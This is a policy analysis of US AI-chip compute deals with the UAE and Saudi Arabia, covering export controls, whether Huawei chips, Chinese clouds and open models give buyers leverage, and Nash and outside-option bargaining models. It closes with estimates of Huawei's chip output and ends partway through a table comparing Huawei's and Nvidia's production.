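# Chinese AI chips, clouds and open models as an alternative to US compute deals, and their effect on US power to demand safety obligations

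## Compute deals, their conditions and the dispute over Chinese alternatives

A compute deal is an agreement or export licence that lets a state or its companies obtain US chips for artificial intelligence (AI), or services that run on those chips. In 2025 the United States made such deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both are partner states, meaning countries the United States is willing to supply with advanced AI chips, as is Malaysia. The US government attaches conditions to these sales, and those published so far have mostly served to keep the chips away from China. Some proposals would add duties concerning the safety of AI itself. How much Washington can ask depends in part on what a buyer could get elsewhere, which negotiation theorists call its outside option. The main alternative supplier of AI chips is China, and specialists disagree sharply about how good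 the Chinese option is.

### What a partner state buys

Any compute deal centers on AI accelerators, chips built to train AI models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known accelerators, its graphics processing units (GPUs). Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, makes a rival line called Ascend. Accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds them data. The supply of this memory limits how many accelerators a manufacturer can make.

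Few governments want chips alone, and the UAE project shows what usually comes with them. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), beginning with a 1GW data centre, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, builds the campus, while American companies run the data centres and sell cloud services from them to the wider region. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington listed the firms behind the first project, Stargate UAE, as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They planned to have 200 megawatts of it ready in 2026. The UAE therefore gets chips, the buildings and power to run them, a cloud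 business and a close tie to OpenAI.

Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, estimated that the full 5GW campus would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, in a post quoted by The National (2025). That is about two kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment. He said the campus was bigger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced up to then.

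A customer can also rent chips instead of buying them. Using chips over a network from another country is called remote access, and for years the export rules did not cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those rules, had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and therefore exports nothing. A Chinese firm could therefore go to a third country to rent American chips that it could not have bought.

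### Why the United States can set terms

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides the framework for regulating exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American firms design, but under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can still require a licence for goods made abroad with US technology. Switching to another American supplier, such as AMD or Qualcomm, does not help buyers either, because those chips need the same approvals and no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell generation for training, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

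BIS began using this power in October 2022, when it imposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. It has since expanded them "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In 2023 it extended licensing to many third countries, including the Gulf states. By autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to any company worldwide whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

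In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's abstract, the rule also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Industry protested, as did US partners and allies. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it declined to enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule eighteen months later, in November 2026. It also restricts remote access by Chinese companies and requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia.

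The unveiling in Abu Dhabi came two days after the May 2025 announcement. The Diffusion Rule would have set terms for tiers of countries. Without it, Washington negotiated terms with each buyer separately, and a buyer's alternatives matter more in such negotiations.

### Security conditions and safety obligations

Two kinds of duty could appear in a compute deal, and people often run them together under the word "security".

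A security condition is a duty meant to keep chips, computing power or model weights from reaching China or other barred users. For example, a "know your customer" check requires a data centre to establish which company is renting its machines and who owns that company. Other conditions are meant to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to a user or country that the licence does not allow. An operator might have to account for every server it has received and let inspectors count them.

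A safety obligation is a duty meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems themselves. A deal might require any company that trains a large model on the supplied chips to test, before release, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Or it might require the data centre to notify a government before a customer starts a training run above a certain size.

A deal's security conditions can all be met while the harm that safety obligations are meant to prevent still happens. For example, a chip might never leave its rack in Abu Dhabi, yet a fully vetted, non-Chinese customer could use it to train a dangerous model without testing it. Conversely, a smuggled chip used to recommend videos in Shenzhen breaks the security conditions without causing that harm. The two kinds of requirement overlap somewhat, since an operator that knows its customers well could more easily report their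 training runs, but a promise to vet customers doesn't commit the operator to reporting those runs.

### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to

The UAE accepted investment and security conditions in the May agreement. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. According to the Commerce Department, the two governments would also work together on know-your-customer rules for the campus, and only US hyperscalers (the operators of the largest clouds) and approved cloud providers would have access to its computing power. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its operations.

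None of this is a safety obligation. The closest wording in the published texts is in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which pairs "robust US security standards" with "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The ministry did not specify those efforts. It announced a joint working group, due within 30 days, to monitor progress, which could in principle take up safety questions later.

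The Saudi texts are less detailed. During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two countries signed a memorandum on AI that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Alexandra Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* reports that the White House had no further details to give when she asked. A joint statement on a wider AI partnership, reproduced in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement on the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*, covers semiconductor supply, AI applications, infrastructure, investment and the training of national talent. It refers to "shared security commitments" without listing any, and it does not require anyone to test models or report incidents.

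Exporting the chips requires a licence, even where a framework agreement exists. On 19 November 2025, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Under the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both firms may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)".

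That wording doesn't make clear whether the two companies share the 35,000. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) took it to mean 35,000 each, and the House Republican Policy Committee also counted up to 70,000 in total. The word "equivalent" makes the limit an amount of computing power, so a company that chose a weaker chip could presumably buy more units.

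The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements. They could include safety reporting, such as the size of training runs. But every published term of these deals concerns diversion, access or investment, so the reports more likely cover where the chips are and who uses them.

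The approved amounts were small compared with what the buyers wanted. Humain said on the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, Business Recorder reported, so its licence covered about 6 per cent of that number. In May, unnamed sources had told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. G42's share of the November approvals was 7 per cent of that annual figure. Supplying chips in instalments favours the seller, because a buyer with a half-empty campus has to come back for more, and the government that issues the licences can ask for something new each time.

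Washington then gave up much of that position with the UAE, at least for a while. On 10 July 2026 it moved the country into the group of its closest export-control partners. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) described the change as opening a wide range of sensitive technology to the Emirati government without a licence. G42 and its cloud division Core42 may now buy the most advanced chips without a licence, and so may eight US companies for their projects in the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department justified the step by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its standing as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and its investments in the United States. Chip access had become one part of a much larger relationship that includes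 American military protection, and China does not offer the Emirates a substitute for that, whatever chips Huawei can supply.

The licence-free status of G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies or BIS renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control specialists had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. Nobody has said what becoming a US company would involve. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to seek renewal and leave G42's structure alone. If Washington did insist on the change, it would be asking for control of a national champion, which is a heavier demand than any testing or reporting duty described above but is not a safety obligation.

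### The dispute over China

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI when these deals took shape, and Nvidia both argue that a country will buy from Huawei if it cannot get American chips, or can get them only on onerous terms. In export-control debates, this replacement of withheld US supply by a foreign supplier is called backfill.

The worry is that a lost sale has lasting effects. A country that fills its data centres with Ascend chips trains its engineers on Huawei's software, then buys its next chips from Huawei too, because switching systems is expensive. Huawei gains money and experience it can use to make better chips. The United States loses its say over those data centres, including the power to impose conditions on them. If this is right, then beyond a certain point stricter conditions defeat their own purpose, whether they concern diversion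 or safety. The official case for the Gulf deals is similar. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the UAE agreement as a way of "extending the world's leading American tech stack" to a strategic partner, where "stack" means the full set of chips, cloud services and models.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument because every refused licence costs it revenue. *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule from the day the Biden administration announced it. Business Recorder gave an estimate of $1 billion for 35,000 Blackwell chips. At that price, Humain's plan for 600,000 chips would be worth about $17 billion to Nvidia. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

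Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, is among those who reply that Huawei cannot supply these buyers, mainly because it makes too few accelerators to fill a large foreign order, and also because its chips are too weak. China's own AI companies want the same chips, so exports would leave a shortage at home. On this view, a partner state's threat to buy from Huawei carries little weight, because rejecting an American offer would mean giving up its data centre. If so, Washington can ask for more than it does. McGuire does not sell chips, but he is not a neutral party either, having worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote the Diffusion Rule. His main concern is the controls on China itself, so applying his argument to safety obligations extends it.

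The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different buyers. Huawei may well be able to supply a ministry that wants a few thousand chips, but not a 5GW campus. A shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence of a shortage in 2030, and a government planning a decade of construction may accept a worse chip now to have a second supplier later. Whether Chinese chips are a viable alternative therefore depends on the buyer, the order and the year, and cannot be judged from a single figure for Chinese output.

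Washington has also tried to make Chinese chips a worse option. The Commerce Department issued guidance on them the same day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. Nextgov/FCW described the guidance as treating the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of US export controls. BIS issued a revised press release three days later, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Foreign buyers therefore have to weigh legal risk along with price and performance. That risk is in slight tension with the claim that buyers can easily turn to Huawei, though a government that believed the claim would have good reason to issue such a warning.

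### Three Chinese offers, and the evidence about them

China offers partner states three different things, and each replaces a different part of an American deal.

Chips are the most direct substitute. A state that buys Ascend accelerators owns its hardware and needs no American licence for it, although the May 2025 guidance casts some doubt on how safe that is. The dispute between Sacks and McGuire is mostly about this offer.

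A ministry or bank can also rent computing power from Alibaba, Huawei or another Chinese cloud provider without choosing a chip. This suits customers who want a working service, and it takes far fewer accelerators than equipping a national campus. It does little for a state that wants to own large-scale capacity, as both Gulf buyers do.

The third offer is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong ones. These replace American models, not accelerators, and a country that adopts them may want more American chips to run them. For safety obligations, they may matter more than Huawei does. If the United States placed its duties on American model developers, a buyer could avoid those duties by running a Chinese model on licensed Nvidia hardware. Duties on the data centre would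 be harder to avoid this way, because they would apply whichever model was running.

The evidence is uneven. Estimates of Huawei's production bear on how many chips could be exported, but not on who would want them. Counts of cloud customers and model downloads show real use abroad, but people choose Chinese services for many reasons, mainly price, and seldom because of a condition in a US licence. Government purchases in which Huawei competed are closer to the actual choice between US and Chinese suppliers, but they are few, and the losing bids usually stay secret. The most useful cases are those in which Washington tightened or relaxed its terms for a country and we can see how the buyer responded. Nearly all of these concern security conditions. There is no published case of a partner state facing a safety obligation in a compute deal. We therefore have to infer how a state would respond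 from the security cases, and from older deals over loans, weapons and nuclear reactors in which the seller attached demands and the buyer had alternatives.

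## What bargaining theory says about a rival supplier

Sacks and McGuire disagree about how much a partner state loses by rejecting an American offer. Bargaining theory can be used to describe that loss and compare it across buyers. Security conditions and safety obligations are treated alike in the theory, because only the burden on the buyer matters. The theorists and experimenters cited below studied bargaining over money, and none of them tested either kind of requirement.

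### The heaviest condition a buyer will bear

Suppose a US deal is worth U to the buyer before any conditions, and meeting the conditions costs the buyer c. That cost includes the salaries of compliance staff, but also lost customers, delay and some loss of control over the buyer's own data centre. A Chinese supplier offers something worth H if it arrives and works, and the chance of that is p. Taking the Chinese offer may bring American penalties, with an expected cost of s. The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips created a risk of this kind. The buyer accepts the US deal if

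U − c ≥ pH − s

so the heaviest condition it will bear, c*, is

c* = U − pH + s

A buyer can also turn down both suppliers. If pH − s is below zero, buying nothing is the better fallback, and c* equals U.

Two invented cases show how much the conditions a state will accept can vary. In the first, a state wants a large cluster of chips to train AI models. An American cluster is worth 100 to it before any conditions. A Chinese cluster would be worth 40 if delivered, but the chance of delivery is 50%, and the expected penalties for choosing it are 10. The Chinese offer is worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10, so the state will accept conditions that reduce the value of the American offer by up to 90.

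In the other case, a ministry wants a small inference project, perhaps a chatbot for its civil servants. The American version is worth 20. The Chinese version is worth 18 if delivered, but it has a 90 per cent chance of delivery and carries expected penalties of 2. The Chinese offer is therefore worth 0.9 × 18 − 2 = 14.2, so c* is only 20 − 14.2 = 5.8. An inspection regime that cost each buyer 6 would lead the ministry to choose the Chinese offer, but would hardly matter to the state with the cluster.

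Washington can therefore have strong leverage over one buyer and weak leverage over another in the same country and year. More reliable Chinese delivery would not change the cluster case much, because the Chinese product is so much worse for that job. Even with p at 1, c* is still 70. The chance of delivery matters a great deal for the ministry, where a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 would raise c* from 5.8 to 13.9.

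Washington controls s, at least partly, and raising it from 10 to 20 in the cluster case brings c* to 100. Heavier penalties don't raise c* further, because the buyer already prefers an empty site to the Chinese offer, and no penalty on Chinese chips makes an American deal worth more than U.

### How the two sides share the gain

The value c* is the upper limit on the conditions Washington could get. It would reach that limit only if it took the whole gain from the deal, and the buyer will want some of it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties divide such a gain. Each party has a disagreement payoff, which it gets if they reach no agreement. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over these payoffs. If both care only about the amount they receive and not about risk, each gets its disagreement payoff plus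 half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted from the total.

If a deal creates a surplus of 100 and neither side has a fallback, they split it evenly and each gets 50. If the buyer also has a Chinese offer worth 10, and that offer counts as its disagreement point, the buyer gets 10 plus half of the remaining 90, for a total of 55.

Nash's 1950 rule leaves out the haggling. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models it in two ways, both with alternating offers. In one model the parties want to settle because they would rather have a deal sooner, and in the other because the talks might break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, the outcome that rational players would reach. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, that outcome approaches Nash's.

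The figure of 55 looks doubtful once the model includes the haggling. A buyer who expects 50 from continuing to negotiate would lose 40 by leaving for an offer worth 10. The seller knows this and can ignore the threat. Under what economists call the outside option principle, a fallback matters only if it beats what the buyer would get anyway. A Chinese offer worth 10 therefore leaves the buyer at 50, while an offer worth 60 would force Washington to concede 60 but no more, since the buyer has no better offer. Under the disagreement-point rule, the same offer would bring the buyer 80.

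*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the exact threshold above which a fallback changes how the surplus is split. Let δ be the fraction of a payoff's value that survives one round of delay. If both parties are equally patient and neither has a fallback, whoever makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). The threshold is δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 it is about 47% of the surplus, and it approaches 50% as delay reduces the payoff less.

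The table applies both rules to the invented cases, on the assumption that a condition benefits Washington as much as it burdens the buyer and that Washington gains nothing else from the sale.

| | Training cluster | Inference project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the US deal (U) | 100 | 20 |
| Value of the Chinese fallback (pH − s) | 10 | 14.2 |
| Heaviest bearable condition (c*) | 90 | 5.8 |
| Agreed conditions if the fallback is the disagreement point | 45 | 2.9 |
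| Agreed conditions under the outside option principle | 50 | 5.8 |

The principle makes the Chinese offer irrelevant for the cluster, but the offer sets the terms for the ministry, since 14.2 is more than half of 20. Washington does better under the principle in both cases, because a buyer with a good fallback gets the value of that fallback but no share of the rest.

Which rule is right depends partly on how the talks can fail. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish between one party walking out and a breakdown that neither side chose. A war or a change of government could end a chip negotiation and leave the buyer with only the Chinese offer. This risk makes the offer count towards the disagreement point, but at a discount. A fallback worth b after a breakdown counts as λb/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate of such breakdowns and ρ is the buyer's discount rate. If the two rates are equal,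 and the seller is as patient as the buyer but has no fallback, the Chinese offer of 10 counts as 5 and the buyer gets 52.5.

The principle also depends on when a party may leave. It holds if a party can leave only after refusing an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to improve its terms. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat 1998) reviews models with other rules. A party that can leave as soon as the other side refuses in effect makes a final offer. If its threat is credible, it can keep everything except the value of the other side's fallback. Washington could then push conditions up to c*. If both sides can make such threats, even a worthless fallback can change the result, and the model no longer predicts a single outcome.

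An export licence with fixed terms works as a final offer only if the buyer believes that Washington would rather lose the sale than reopen the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about whether negotiators can bind themselves in this way. The Diffusion Rule was a serious attempt to do so, but a new administration announced its end within four months. Country-by-country deals are even easier to reopen. Binmore and his co-authors also warn that small changes to the bargaining rules can alter the result, and that a somewhat different model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten leads to strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

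### How people bargain in experiments

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two rules' predictions with how people bargained in the laboratory. The conventional method treats the fallback as Nash's disagreement point. The outside option principle comes from working out the best strategies in a model of the bargaining process, where a fallback is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually take it. The principle performed well against the conventional method.

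Later results are more mixed. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Bargainers often wasted part of the available gain, and players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Still, behaviour tended to differ between situations in the direction the theory predicted, though the theory was less accurate about the size of the differences.

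One experiment is especially hard to reconcile with the principle. Zwick and Mak describe it in *Gaming with Fairness*. Weg and Zwick had pairs of people divide $20 by alternating offers. Each round of delay cost one player $2.00 and the other only $0.10, which put the player with the lower cost in a much stronger position. In half of the conditions, either player could also quit, which left both with nothing and still liable for the costs so far. Quitting was never worthwhile, so in theory the option should have made no difference.

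The option to quit made a large difference in games where the stronger player moved first and had held that role three times. Without the option, the stronger player got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of these games. With it, that never happened. Yet the weaker players quit in only 4 of 108 games. If officials react in a similar way, a partner state could win lighter conditions by being visibly free to leave, even if no Chinese offer were worth taking.

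Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that people also make less use of a strong bargaining position than theory predicts. This was true even though subjects earned their disagreement payoffs (what each would get without a deal) instead of being given them, and one side's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total in about a quarter of cases.

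The outside option principle did better in a setting that resembles diplomacy in one respect. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) studied informal agreements between people who are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. They compared versions of two classical rules: "split-the-difference", which gives each side its fallback plus half of the remaining gain, and "deal-me-out", which is another name for the outside option principle. A version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation clearly did best.

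Governments have analysts and months to prepare, so they may follow the theory more closely than laboratory subjects do. But they also answer to publics that dislike humiliating terms, which makes them follow it less closely. So a poor Chinese offer probably lightens American conditions somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. In the cluster case, the two rules differ by only 5 out of 100, so how much Washington wants the sale could easily matter more.

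### Where real buyers and sellers depart from the model

Washington also wants investment, influence and revenue for American companies from a sale, which the calculations so far have left out. Suppose these are worth 40 to it in the cluster case. The total gain is then 140, and an equal split gives each side 70. The buyer gets its 70 with conditions that reduce its gain by only 30, down from 50, although its c* is still 90. Belief in backfill has the same effect. If officials think a lost sale would strengthen Huawei, they value the sale more and will settle for weaker conditions, even when the buyer doesn't seriously intend to buy Chinese chips.

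Patience also affects each side's share of the surplus. In the model where delay is costly and offers follow each other very quickly, a party's share equals the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A buyer who loses 2 per cent of the deal's value each month, facing a seller who loses 1 per cent, gets a third of the surplus instead of half. A buyer paying for a half-empty campus could plausibly be in that position. An American administration that has promised investment before an election could also be the less patient side.

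The formula treats the decision as all or nothing, but buyers can mix suppliers. A state might train models on Nvidia chips and rent Chinese computing power for routine government work. A Chinese offer could then take the routine work from American firms without giving the state much leverage over the terms for the training chips. Washington could respond by selling both as a package. For a state with both of the invented projects, c* for the package is 90 + 5.8 = 95.8, however the cost is divided between them. If Washington sold to the two projects separately, conditions that cost 10 on each would lose the ministry's business. The state would accept the same conditions in a package, at a total cost of 20, because it needs the cluster.

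Each side also contains several parties with different aims. In the US, the Commerce Department, the White House, Congress and Nvidia want different things, and the buyer's state AI company may value a deal that its foreign ministry finds intrusive. The theory's predictions become much less definite when more than two parties must agree. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing a division that all of them must accept. If a payoff keeps at least half its value after a round of delay, every possible division is an equilibrium. U and c also depend on who is deciding. An official who would have to admit inspectors may put c far higher than the company waiting for its chips.

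The Chinese offer may also improve during negotiations. In a model by Rubio that Cunyat describes, a changing fallback affects the outcome if it exceeds the ordinary bargaining payoff in even one period. Suppose H in the cluster case will rise to 80 and p to 0.8. With s still at 10, the Chinese offer will then be worth 54, enough to affect the outcome under the outside option principle. A buyer that can wait has some leverage today from the expected improvement, though less the further off it is.

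Nobody knows how good the Chinese offer will become. Cunyat also discusses work by Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics on fallbacks of unknown value, in which the result depends heavily on when the parties learn that value. With some timings, the parties leave for their fallbacks before they know what these are worth. Similarly, a buyer might sign with Huawei based on a production plan, before knowing whether the chips will be made.

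Finally, some safety obligations benefit the buyer, so c should be the net cost. Requiring data-centre operators to report serious AI incidents would cost the host country something, but its government would also learn about dangers at home. If the requirement cost the ministry 8 and brought it warnings worth 3, the net cost would be 5, below its limit of 5.8. Other obligations mostly protect people elsewhere. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon reduces a risk to every country, so a small state gets only a fraction of the benefit. If it bears the whole cost of the test, its c is close to the full cost, unless Chinese suppliers agree to require the same test.

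## Measurements of Chinese chip output and performance

The value of a Chinese offer to a partner state depends on how well the chips work (H in the bargaining formula) and whether they arrive (p). Most published evidence on these two questions is about Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI accelerators. Analysts collected it for the debate over selling chips to China itself, so hardly any of it covers the terms of compute deals. The evidence is relevant to both security conditions and safety obligations.

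### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows, and the parts come from different factories. One factory makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, on wafers. Another stacks memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory. A packaging firm then mounts both on a base that connects them through thousands of fine wires.

It relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for logic dies. US and allied export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. SMIC therefore prints its finest patterns in several exposures on older machines, which is slow and costly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's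 chips, reaches about 224 million.

Defects reduce yield, the share of dies that work, more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI dies are larger. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The formula gives about 18 per cent for the roughly 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the 950. Each wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so the switch would more than triple the number of working dies per wafer. SMIC's true yields may be quite different, but this increase is probably why Huawei accepted a smaller die.

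SMIC can also make up for poor yields by using more wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected a single-digit percentage of that capacity to yield more than a million Ascend dies. Some of SMIC's equipment reached it through gaps in export controls. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described two SMIC buildings with an automated track carrying wafers between them. The US had sanctioned one building, but the other could still import tools for older kinds of chip.

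Until recently Huawei could also use dies made by Taiwan's TSMC, of which it obtained about 2.9 million in breach of US export controls. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the stock was enough for 800,000 910B chips, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910C chips, which use two. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026.

Patel and colleagues regarded memory as the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip output. China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, of which Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their full enforcement. A Huawei 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million would equip about 1.6 million chips. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, was only starting to produce high-bandwidth memory. They forecast that it would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough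 for 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips.

Huawei responded by splitting the 950 into two versions. The 950PR probably uses a slower type of memory that CXMT already mass-produces, while the 950DT uses the scarce high-bandwidth memory.

Packaging is harder to measure. A failed package wastes the good dies and memory already in it, and Epoch AI assumes that one in five 910-series packages fails. Notebookcheck described the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to overheating. Packaging will matter more because Huawei plans to quadruple computing power between the 950 and the 970, which is due in 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 per cent to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon into each package. But China has long experience in packaging, and export controls cover few of the tools.

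### Estimates for 2025 to 2027

Published figures for 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. The low figure came from the Trump administration and left out the stock of TSMC dies, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*, which explains part of the gap. Patel and colleagues called the official number far too low, after counting dies from both manufacturers and calculating how many the available memory could support.

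Reports of Huawei's plans fall in between. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The same plan allowed for up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies could make at most 800,000 of them.

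Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million chips. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

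Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It is also closer than it first seems to the forecast by Patel and colleagues, who assumed no foreign memory and thought slower memory unsuitable for leading models. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to the 240,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

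Analysts add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 950 counts as about 0.5 and its 910C as about 0.8, so its 1.5 million chips come to some 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI credits Nvidia with 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is just under 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The institute expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, between 1 and 2 per cent of US output.

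Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could produce around 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. In its model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Because Huawei gets less computing power from each gigabyte, more memory would close only part of the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, the model puts its output at 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

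In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese production capacity for high-bandwidth memory increases 18-fold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and a foreign buyer might care more about that growth.

### The Council on Foreign Relations calculation

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, makes the best-known case against Huawei as a rival. President Trump had just decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which McGuire opposed. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by each chip's total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed that US export rules also use.

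| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.125 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | about 5% | about 4% | about 2% |

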